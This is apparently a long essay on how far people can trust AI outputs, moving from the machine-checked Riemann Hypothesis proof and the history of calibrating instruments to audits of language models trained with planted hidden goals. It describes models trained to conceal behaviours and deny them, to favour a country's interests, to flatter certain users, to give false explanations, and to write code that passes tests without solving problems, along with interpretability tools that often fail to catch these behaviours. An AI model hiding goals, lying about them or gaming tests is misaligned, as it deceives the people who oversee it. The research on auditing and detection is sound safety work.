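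Mistakes like these can't lead anyone to accept a bogus proof, since a false statement has no valid one. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too weak. Suppose someone had added a clause limiting the claim to zeros at a height below three trillion. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian established that much by computation in 2021, and every kernel would have accepted a proof of it. Experts therefore had to read the definition. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that specialists in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition.

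Checking that the code compiles is mainly a matter of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory and he had to borrow one with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann archive and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without errors on the day of the release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

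**Does it prove that statement?** Code can compile and still prove something else. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard notes that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A long program could also redefine a term without readers noticing. To rule this out for the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a short file containing only the statement, a gap for the proof, and a link to Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in this file. Sutherland also confirmed that the archive's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

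An invalid proof can pass the check by exploiting a bug in the kernel, the program that checks it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that nanoda, an independent kernel, had also missed the error. Kernels written by different people are less likely to share mistakes, but they still can.

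Breitner responded to that summer's bugs by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. Someone still has to check that proof, and to trust the compiler and the hardware. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine. (Breitner also says that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.)

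The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported file. A day later, Maier still listed the official kernel's check of that file as unfinished, although the kernel had accepted every module separately. Later work made this discrepancy unimportant. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same results in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the rewritten proof through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

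### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

A determined person could now survey the proof, since reading its 76,000 lines at one a minute would take about 32 working weeks. But like Beisbart's Susan, she might check every step without seeing how the steps fit together. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's summary of the situation in late November: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

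Mathematicians have a fairly clear picture of the argument's outline, but not of its hard part. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end two days after its release.

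Some philosophers think that this disqualifies it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs should be intelligible and shareable. They think a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem that isn't testimony, since a mathematician can in principle check it alone. Benjamin Friedman makes a related point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

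That is accurate for most people, who believe the Riemann hypothesis because experts have announced that the checks succeeded. But the authority differs from Simon's, because a doubter can download the exported proof and repeat the check. Sutherland gives the commands, and the check needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. The doubter has to trust some software, which she can choose or write herself, but she doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

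De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding is missing, and mathematicians agree with them. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematics to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. But a person can be justified in believing a theorem without that understanding.

### How well people check proofs

Experts who read a human proof have not always been able to settle whether it is correct, though people might still prefer a proof that experts have read. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. Referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

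Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a more recent case. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil was passing on reports of problems that readers had found with the help of AI models. The proof was only a draft, and Conrad hadn't endorsed it, but the case shows how slowly even an expert can check a long argument.

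The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is a fairer test because mathematicians had long accepted it. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Many mathematicians considered it complete in the early 1980s, but the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. The company Axiom Math, which announced a machine-checked version in autumn 2026, reported further errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

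This history supports both sides. Human readers had missed errors for decades, but the theorem was still true. People who understand an argument can often tell which errors they could repair, whereas a kernel rejects a proof for a single bad step, even if the step is easy to fix.

To confirm that the formal version states the right theorem, a reader would need to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence against some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition accidentally let extra groups into the list,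 the theorem would only be weaker, and the proof could still succeed.

### Why the method stops short of goals

The Riemann proof is the clearest case of justified reliance without insight. Nobody knows how Claude found it, but relying on it doesn't require knowing that or how often Claude is right, because the check tests this particular proof. The check would work just as well if the proof had come from a reward-seeking model. It does require an exact statement of what is to be proved, which mathematicians had for the Riemann hypothesis long before they had a proof.

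Nobody has a formal statement of the claim "this model has no harmful goal". The model itself is easy to formalise, since a trained network is a mathematical function completely defined by the file of its numbers. To formalise "harmful goal", someone would have to specify, in terms of strings of text, which situations and outcomes count, how much steering towards an outcome makes it a goal, and which outcomes are harmful. Two careful people would write different definitions, and neither could look up the right one in a textbook.

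A defender of certificates can rightly reply that parts of the claim could be formalised. For example, purchase requests might follow a fixed template in which suppliers A and B offer the same product at whole-pound prices from £1 to £1,000. The claim that the model never picks A when A is more expensive is then exact, and a computer could check it by trying all of the requests it covers, of which there are only 499,500. Researchers have also proved properties of networks over ranges of inputs too large to try one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units and took five numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so "far away" could be defined as more than a certain number of feet.

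This works much less well for a language model with a hidden goal. The model might choose the cheaper supplier whenever the prices are side by side and still favour A when it summarises product reviews. The fairness of a summary can't be measured like a distance in feet. The reviewer could keep adding properties to the list, but each would rule out only a form of favouritism that somebody had already thought of.

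A formal property can also be too strict. Some string of nonsense would probably make a harmless model pick the more expensive supplier, much as the printed patch made image classifiers report a toaster. The claim that the model *never* does so would then be false, so it could not be proved. The reviewer could settle for "in at least 99.9 per cent of requests of this kind", but she would then have to define the kind, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

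The reply is strongest for the ordinary software around the model. A company could prove that its purchasing system never sends an order above £10,000 without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. The approval rule limits the harm that a hidden goal could cause, and a proof that the rule always holds may be more useful to the reviewer than another favourable report. But the proof doesn't show whether the model has a hidden goal, and the model could still steer smaller orders.

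She should also be careful about who writes the formal statement. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib long before Alpöge's proof, and the people who wrote it had nothing to gain from making it easy to prove. An AI interpreter that chose which properties to prove could choose weak ones and prove them all. Its certificate also would not cover the English report that came with it. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's announcements did not correspond to the written proof. The Lean check was therefore no evidence that the written argument was sound.

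A report that a model has a hidden goal can come with a simple certificate, namely a list of decisions in which the model favours that goal for no good reason. There is no such certificate for a report that a model has no hidden goal, so the reviewer's confidence in that report has to come from evidence about the interpreter.

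## How an instrument can be calibrated when nothing else measures the same thing

People usually find out whether an instrument is reliable by calibrating it, which means testing it on cases whose answer they already know. A shopkeeper can test her scales with a one-kilogram weight. But a reviewer who tries an AI interpreter on a real model has no other way of finding out whether that model has a hidden goal, which is why she needs the interpreter. Computational reliabilism requires reasons to think the interpreter is reliable, so it is of little use to her unless she can get those reasons without already knowing the answer. The people who built the first gravitational-wave detectors and the first thermometers had much the same problem.

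### The experimenter's regress

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars that were supposed to vibrate when a wave passed. Six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber was recording noise, or the other detectors weren't good enough.

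The sociologist Harry Collins, who began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, argued that repeating the experiment could not settle the matter on its own. A good detector is one that gives the right answer, which depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To find that out, "we must build a good gravity wave detector and have a look" (Collins, quoted in a University of Pittsburgh handout). But nobody can tell whether a detector is good without already knowing the right answer. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins 2016) dates the argument to 1975 and its name, the experimenter's regress, to 1985.

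The regress is not a problem where success is obvious. Collins also studied scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. They never doubted that it should work, and they were always sure whether a particular one was working. He thinks the physicists studying gravitational waves escaped the regress only by negotiation, partly shaped by their careers and their social and intellectual interests. If the same is true of AI interpreters, a company and a reviewer might agree that an interpreter is good without any evidence that it is.

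### Substitute signals

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thinks that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets them out. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's findings. They had also put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's method of analysis did not pick up such pulses. Because real waves might produce longer pulses than the artificial ones, the critics also searched for long pulses and ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, but they still found nothing.

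The electrostatic pulses were substitutes for gravitational waves, and Collins denies that a detector's success with a substitute is an independent reason to think it reliable. According to a Cardiff University page on Collins's work, Weber could have defended his results for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as substitutes. He could even have rejected the tests in which researchers shook a detector with the gravity of moving objects, because the pull of a nearby object isn't a wave from far away.

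Weber could have done this without contradicting himself, but he would have had to explain how a wave could make a bar ring in a way that his analysis detected when a pulse of similar energy could not. Franklin adds in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not typical, because in most experiments the substitute signal is not seriously disputed.

Calibration is only one of the strategies on Franklin's list. Chemists who had to dissolve a substance in oil before measuring its spectrum could check that the oil's known spectrum appeared as well. Scientists who thought they had recorded electric discharges in Saturn's rings ruled out lightning, dust and faulty transmission. Physicists can rely on a well-supported theory of the apparatus or of what they are looking for, and can calculate how often chance would produce a similar result.

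Sometimes the best argument for trusting an instrument is its results. Galileo's telescope was crude and might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but false spots would be very unlikely to eclipse one another and obey Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to its period.

Franklin doesn't claim that any of these strategies guarantees a correct result, and calibration can go wrong if people adjust an instrument until it shows what they expect. When Giacomo Morpurgo looked for free quarks, which would carry a third or two thirds of an electron's charge, his apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges. He moved two metal plates further apart, obtained only whole-number charges and reported that he had found no quarks. The adjustment was reasonable, because decades of experiments had shown that ordinary matter carries whole-number charges. But an apparatus that turned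 every charge into a whole number would have passed the same check. Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron once it matched their theory, and later experiments settled on a different value.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

The makers of early thermometers had nothing better to compare them with. They could mark where a liquid stood in melting ice and in boiling water and divide the distance into a hundred equal parts. Thermometers made this way had to agree at 0 and 100, but those filled with different liquids disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26, according to a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*.

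To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which only a thermometer could measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). We use a law to infer a quantity we can't observe from one we can, but we can't test the law without already knowing the unobserved quantity.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without solving this problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that at high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when the air in them had different densities. If a body has only one temperature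 at a time, two thermometers that give different readings of it can't both be right. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a standard for precise work without knowing any true temperature.

This answers part of Collins's argument, because checking an instrument for consistency tests it without requiring anyone to know the right answer. A reviewer could use the same test. Suppose a company trains two copies of its interpreter from different random starting points, and they give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 models. In each of those 30 cases exactly one copy is wrong, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, and at least one copy has made 15 or more. The reviewer can work this out without knowing which models have hidden goals. But if the copies always agree, that doesn't limit how many mistakes they could have made, since both could be wrong every time.

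Regnault's test had the same limitation. The NYU notes point out that he did not show that air expands evenly, and that he made his comparisons only up to about 340°C. They also describe an earlier dispute about much higher temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and got much lower temperatures. Chang judges that each of their methods was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

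Thermometry improved anyway, because people used each standard to build another that then corrected it. They began with the feeling of hot and cold. The liquid in a tube with no scale usually rose when things felt hotter, which gave them some reason to accept the tube. They then came to trust it more than their hands, because lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, while the liquid in the tube stands at a single height. With such a tube they could test whether water always boils at the same temperature. This mattered because makers had to be sure that fixed points were "actually fixed sharply", as Chang puts it in a quotation in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, and the temperature of steam was steadier.

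Lord Kelvin later used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and those measurements made it possible to correct gas thermometers.

Some of this was convention. Kelvin proposed two absolute scales, one in 1848 and one in 1854. Both put bodies in the same order of hotness, but they differ on which temperature differences are equal. No experiment could show that either was false, and physicists kept the second because it made their laws simpler and fitted the air thermometer. Similarly, people have to decide how strongly a model must steer towards an outcome before they call it a goal. Once they have decided, whether a particular model steers that strongly is a matter of fact, as was whether Regnault's mercury thermometers gave the same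 readings.

### When agreement is good evidence

Regnault compared instruments of the same kind, but the philosopher Ian Hacking thought that agreement between very different kinds could show that what they detect is real. His example was a pattern of small dots, called dense bodies, in certain blood cells. Biologists see the same dots with an ordinary light microscope, a fluorescence microscope and an electron microscope, among others. These instruments work differently and tend to go wrong in different ways. Hacking argued that if the dots were artefacts, it would be a preposterous coincidence for all the microscopes to produce the same pattern.

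The coincidence argument supports a detailed positive finding, such as a preference for one named supplier in one kind of purchase, much better than it supports a report that nothing was found. Suppose there are 100 places in a cell where a dot might appear, and two microscopes each show ten dots. If both sets are random artefacts, the chance of an exact match is about one in 17 million million. Now suppose that two interpreters each report "no hidden goal" for 90 per cent of models, whether or not the models have one. They will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

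It also fails when the instruments share a source of error. Weber had two detectors that registered events at the same moment, which seemed to be Hacking's kind of evidence, but he admitted that a mistake in his program had created false coincidences between them. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart. No wave could have caused those, so his method could produce coincidences without a wave.

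A reviewer can test for this kind of spurious agreement by comparing one interpreter's report on a model with another interpreter's report on an unrelated model. If these mismatched reports seem to agree as often as reports on the same model do, the agreement is not evidence about the models.

Hacking's second argument doesn't rely on agreement between instruments. If a biologist injects fluid into a cell and sees it change shape as she expected, she has more reason to trust both the microscope and what she saw through it. She caused part of what she is looking at, so she knows what the microscope should show.

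### A signal planted in secret

The physicists who continued Weber's search took this idea much further. By 2010 they were using interferometers, which use laser light to compare the lengths of two long arms. LIGO had one in Washington State and one in Louisiana, and shared its data with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave, so the collaborations arranged for a few members to hide artificial signals in the data. The other members had agreed to this but didn't know whether or when it would happen.

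On 16 September 2010, the secret team moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would, producing a signal that looked like two dense stars spiralling into each other. Scientists on duty noticed it within a minute or so and alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the constellation Canis Major, where it seemed to come from. The analysts nicknamed it the Big Dog. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one of them recalls working harder than ever before while wondering whether the secret team was laughing at them.

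Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, first had to find out how often noise alone would produce a signal as strong as the Big Dog. They could not switch off gravitational waves to measure the noise. Instead, they shifted one detector's recording in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so that any remaining match had to be an accident, and counted the matches. A hundred shifts were too few to give a useful figure, so they took four months of data and tried every multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, any of which might have produced a false alarm, they put the overall rate at one every 7,000 years.

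The researchers also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and a cosmic-ray detector for any disturbance that might have caused the signal. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, someone opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was artificial.

The analysts had found the right event, but mistakes in the test, discovered within hours, made two of their results differ from what the secret team had intended. The analysts thought the signal came from two black holes, whereas the team had simulated a neutron star and a black hole. They also placed it in Canis Major, far from the intended position. The secret team had used old software with an outdated model of the waves and a wrong sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for this, they recovered the right values. People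 who calibrate an instrument with artificial cases therefore have to check the cases as well, since a disagreement may come from an error in the instrument or in the case.

The exercise tested everything from the motion of the mirrors to the final vote, including whether hundreds of people would take an inconvenient candidate seriously. Secrecy mattered because analysts who knew they were being tested might have worked differently, as might an AI interpreter that can tell a test from a real audit. The exercise also exposed weaknesses. Slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese research institute, report that a second search, designed to catch bursts of any shape, did not count the Big Dog as a detection. Noise was estimated to produce something similar in that search every 3.27 years, and the threshold for a detection was once every eight years. The search that succeeded compared the data with a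 large set of calculated waveforms, so it had the advantage of a rough description of the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that, in an earlier exercise, a data-quality check had rejected a planted signal because the ground was shaking at one of the sites.

Physicists had to take from Einstein's theory that gravitational waves exist and that a real one would move the mirrors in this way, because a planted signal could not show either. Detecting one planted signal is also very little evidence of how many signals a search will miss. To find out, Abadie and colleagues added large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data and measured what share the search found at each distance.

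No candidates remained after they removed the Big Dog, but they could still set limits on how often mergers happen. Because they knew how far away the search could detect a merger, they concluded with 90 per cent confidence that pairs of neutron stars merge no more than about 1.3 times a year in a cube of space 70 million light years across. The limits were about 16 per cent weaker for pairs that included spinning black holes, because the waveforms in the search assumed no spin. Simulated signals can therefore show how much a mismatch between the waveforms and real signals weakens a search, provided that somebody has thought of the mismatch. LIGO also warned that the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise.

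The first real signal, in September 2015, did come from a merger. Two years later, gamma-ray telescopes recorded a flash within two seconds of another merger, so a different kind of instrument had observed the same event. Physicists can now use real waves to improve the detectors. *Self-calibration of Networks of Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2020) describes a way of combining several detectors' outputs so that a true wave cancels out. Anything left over shows that the detectors disagree. *Bayesian Calibration of Gravitational-Wave Detectors Using Null Streams Without Waveform Assumptions* (2025) develops a version that works for a wave of any shape. Like Regnault's test, this method is best at finding disagreements. To fix the absolute scale, physicists would still need to push a mirror by a known amount in at least one detector.

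### The regress in simulations

The philosopher Axel Gelfert concluded that simulations are not especially prone to Collins's regress. They may seem to be in a worse position than detectors, because nothing from the outside world has to reach them. If a climate model predicts the rainfall of 2100, nobody can look up the answer, and scientists may be tempted to call the model good because it produces the results they expect. Gelfert thinks modellers can test a simulation in enough different ways to avoid this circle, if we understand robustness analysis, the comparison of differently built models, broadly enough.

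Gelfert seems right about the calculation. Modellers can run a program on a simple case whose exact solution they know, or divide space into smaller cells and see whether the answer settles. Neither check requires knowing the rainfall of 2100. But both are only forms of verification, and the equations might still describe clouds incorrectly.

Comparing the results with past measurements helps, but less than it appears to. BSPS's *Tune In and Find Out* notes that most simulation models contain free parameters that modellers have to fit to data. If they have adjusted a model to match the rainfall of the last fifty years, reproducing that rainfall hardly tests it. They need to keep some of the data aside for testing.

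Fields argues in a thesis that laboratory experiments have another advantage. When two experiments conflict, scientists can repeat them and see which result holds up. Repeating a simulation doesn't help as much, because a program that runs the same way each time will reproduce its errors. Fields thinks that we can instead look for agreement among many well-built and diverse models, and that if they don't agree, we may have to admit that we aren't justified in believing any of them. This rule is sensible if the models don't share a mistake, as the two simulations of the Italian epidemic might have done.

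### What the known cases must have in common with the unknown ones

In each of these cases, people tested an instrument on something they knew and then relied on it for something they didn't. The known and unknown cases need not be alike in most respects. An electrostatic pulse in a laboratory is nothing like a distant collision of stars, but an aluminium bar's vibration doesn't show where its energy came from. If the pulse and the gravitational wave from the collision make the bar vibrate in the same way, the pulse can be used in place of the wave to calibrate it.

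A small difference can also ruin the comparison if it affects how the instrument responds. One team that searched for neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, originally designed its detector to record only events that produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The charged currents it was built to study produce muons, but neutral currents don't. The detector could have passed every test on charged currents and still never have recorded a neutral one. A talk listed in University of Pittsburgh's *PSX4 Abstracts* describes the same problem for researchers who use animals to study human diseases. A drug test that works perfectly in mice is useful only if the mice have the relevant part of the human disease.

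Franklin's reply to Collins, like every reply that rests on known cases, therefore depends on the known cases resembling the unknown ones in whatever the instrument responds to. Physicists could argue that their pulses and moving mirrors met this condition because they knew how a bar or a mirror responds to a force. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a trained interpreter. Its developers can calibrate it on planted goals, the counterpart of LIGO's planted signals, but they may not know whether it is responding to the goal or to some trace left by the planting.

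## How AI interpreters perform on models with planted goals

To calibrate an AI interpreter on goals, researchers train a goal into a model, keep it secret from the interpreter and score the interpreter's report against the planted goal. LIGO's secret team did much the same when it moved the detectors' mirrors. Samuel Marks and colleagues established this method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with people as the interpreters. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to deny having this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal.

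That experiment covered one goal in one model, and the teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer. Later researchers used AI agents instead of people, because agents start each investigation afresh, and planted many more behaviours in models. They call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

### AuditBench: ten guesses about each model

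In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four models. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to users who seemed to be researchers at Anthropic.

The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had revealed the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. They trained half of each group only on examples of good behaviour, including answers that did not reveal the planted behaviour. They trained the rest with a method called KTO, which let them also use the original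 admissions as examples of bad answers.

Not all 14 behaviours are goals. Favouring Russia's interests and secretly trying to make users emotionally attached probably are, but becoming peppier as a conversation goes on is just a habit.

The interpreter was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After about 25,000 tokens of work (a token is a word or part of a word), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI system judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

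This scoring is generous. An agent with a list of the 14 behaviours could have named ten at random and been right 71 per cent of the time. Haiku had no such list, so finding the behaviour in a third of runs took some skill, but a reviewer who receives ten guesses still has to decide which to believe. Every target also had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions said there was one to find. AuditBench therefore provides a kind of detection rate but no false-alarm rate. An agent that has to give ten guesses will also give ten about a model with no planted behaviour.

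The three most successful tools used only the target's behaviour. One had the target continue raw text instead of replying in a chat, which raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the target write the *user's* next message (53.2 per cent), and the third supplied the first words of the target's reply (51.6 per cent). In all three, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

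Five other tools used the target's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They included:

- *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that should each correspond to something recognisable
- the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there
- *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions in English about another model's activations
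- *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty.

How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. For models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool, with a success rate of 22.3 per cent overall. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

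Some tools had large effects on particular models that the averages don't show. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, which both read the model's internals. Two tools based on behaviour each reached 15. For the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. But when these models had to write the user's next message, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used that clue to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

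Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than its tools. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have followed up on the hint.

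### Pando: what internals add to asking

A tool that reads a model's internals may seem useful only because nobody tried hard enough to get the same information by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what the tool adds from what asking can reveal. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The rule might be to violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts.

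A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned to give a confident false explanation based on facts the rule didn't use. The rest weren't trained to explain their decisions. An agent then received ten randomly chosen decisions from a model and, in some conditions, the output of one tool. From these, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 worked out a rule, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases.

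Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision about it. The best accuracy anyone could achieve with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If it reveals nothing more, the gain is zero. But very little information can be enough. The formula allows a gain of five percentage points from about 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit.

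The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the agents predicted correctly. Only the agent in the second row saw the models' explanations.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Models without training in explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
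| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| *No AI agent: a program that votes among possible rules* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked better than any of the tools. When it didn't, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if part of its input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea.

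The other methods seem to have measured what information the network contained rather than what it used. A network that is processing a car's colour will contain information about colour whether or not colour affects its decision. For the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2 per cent. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent respectively.

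The last row of the table, for an ordinary program with no access to the models' internals, complicates this modest success. The program found rules that fitted the ten decisions and predicted by a vote among them, and it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models that gave false explanations. It knew in advance what form the rules took. Still, its score suggests that the AI agents were not using all the evidence in the ten decisions, so a tool could have raised their accuracy just by helping them use it. (The limit that Zhong and colleagues prove doesn't exclude this, because it compares ideal predictors.) Relevance patching was better than the program at identifying *which* facts mattered, scoring 78 against 68 on a standard measure, so it probably did supply new information.

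When the rules used four facts, every method predicted about 57 to 61 per cent of decisions correctly, not much better than chance. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend 25 hours searching for improvements. It tried 78 variants, and the best was one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching.

These conditions were very favourable because each rule was short and all the facts it could use were labelled in the input. A hidden goal in a real model may not be short, and the facts it depends on may not be labelled.

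### Asking a model whether it is lying

If a reviewer could tell when a model was lying, she could simply ask it about its goals. In *"Did you lie?"* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors, defining a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to deny a hidden behaviour may not meet that definition, because it may have learned the denial as a reflex, without anything that counts as a belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

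The researchers therefore trained 13 models, based on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, whose written reasoning showed the belief. One model assumed that its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, which is good evidence that the assumption was more than a reflex. On new questions of this kind, models of this type used the user's supposed sex 60 per cent of the time when based on one version of Qwen and 78 per cent when based on the other. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to assume a female user, assumed a male one in 23 per cent of its responses.

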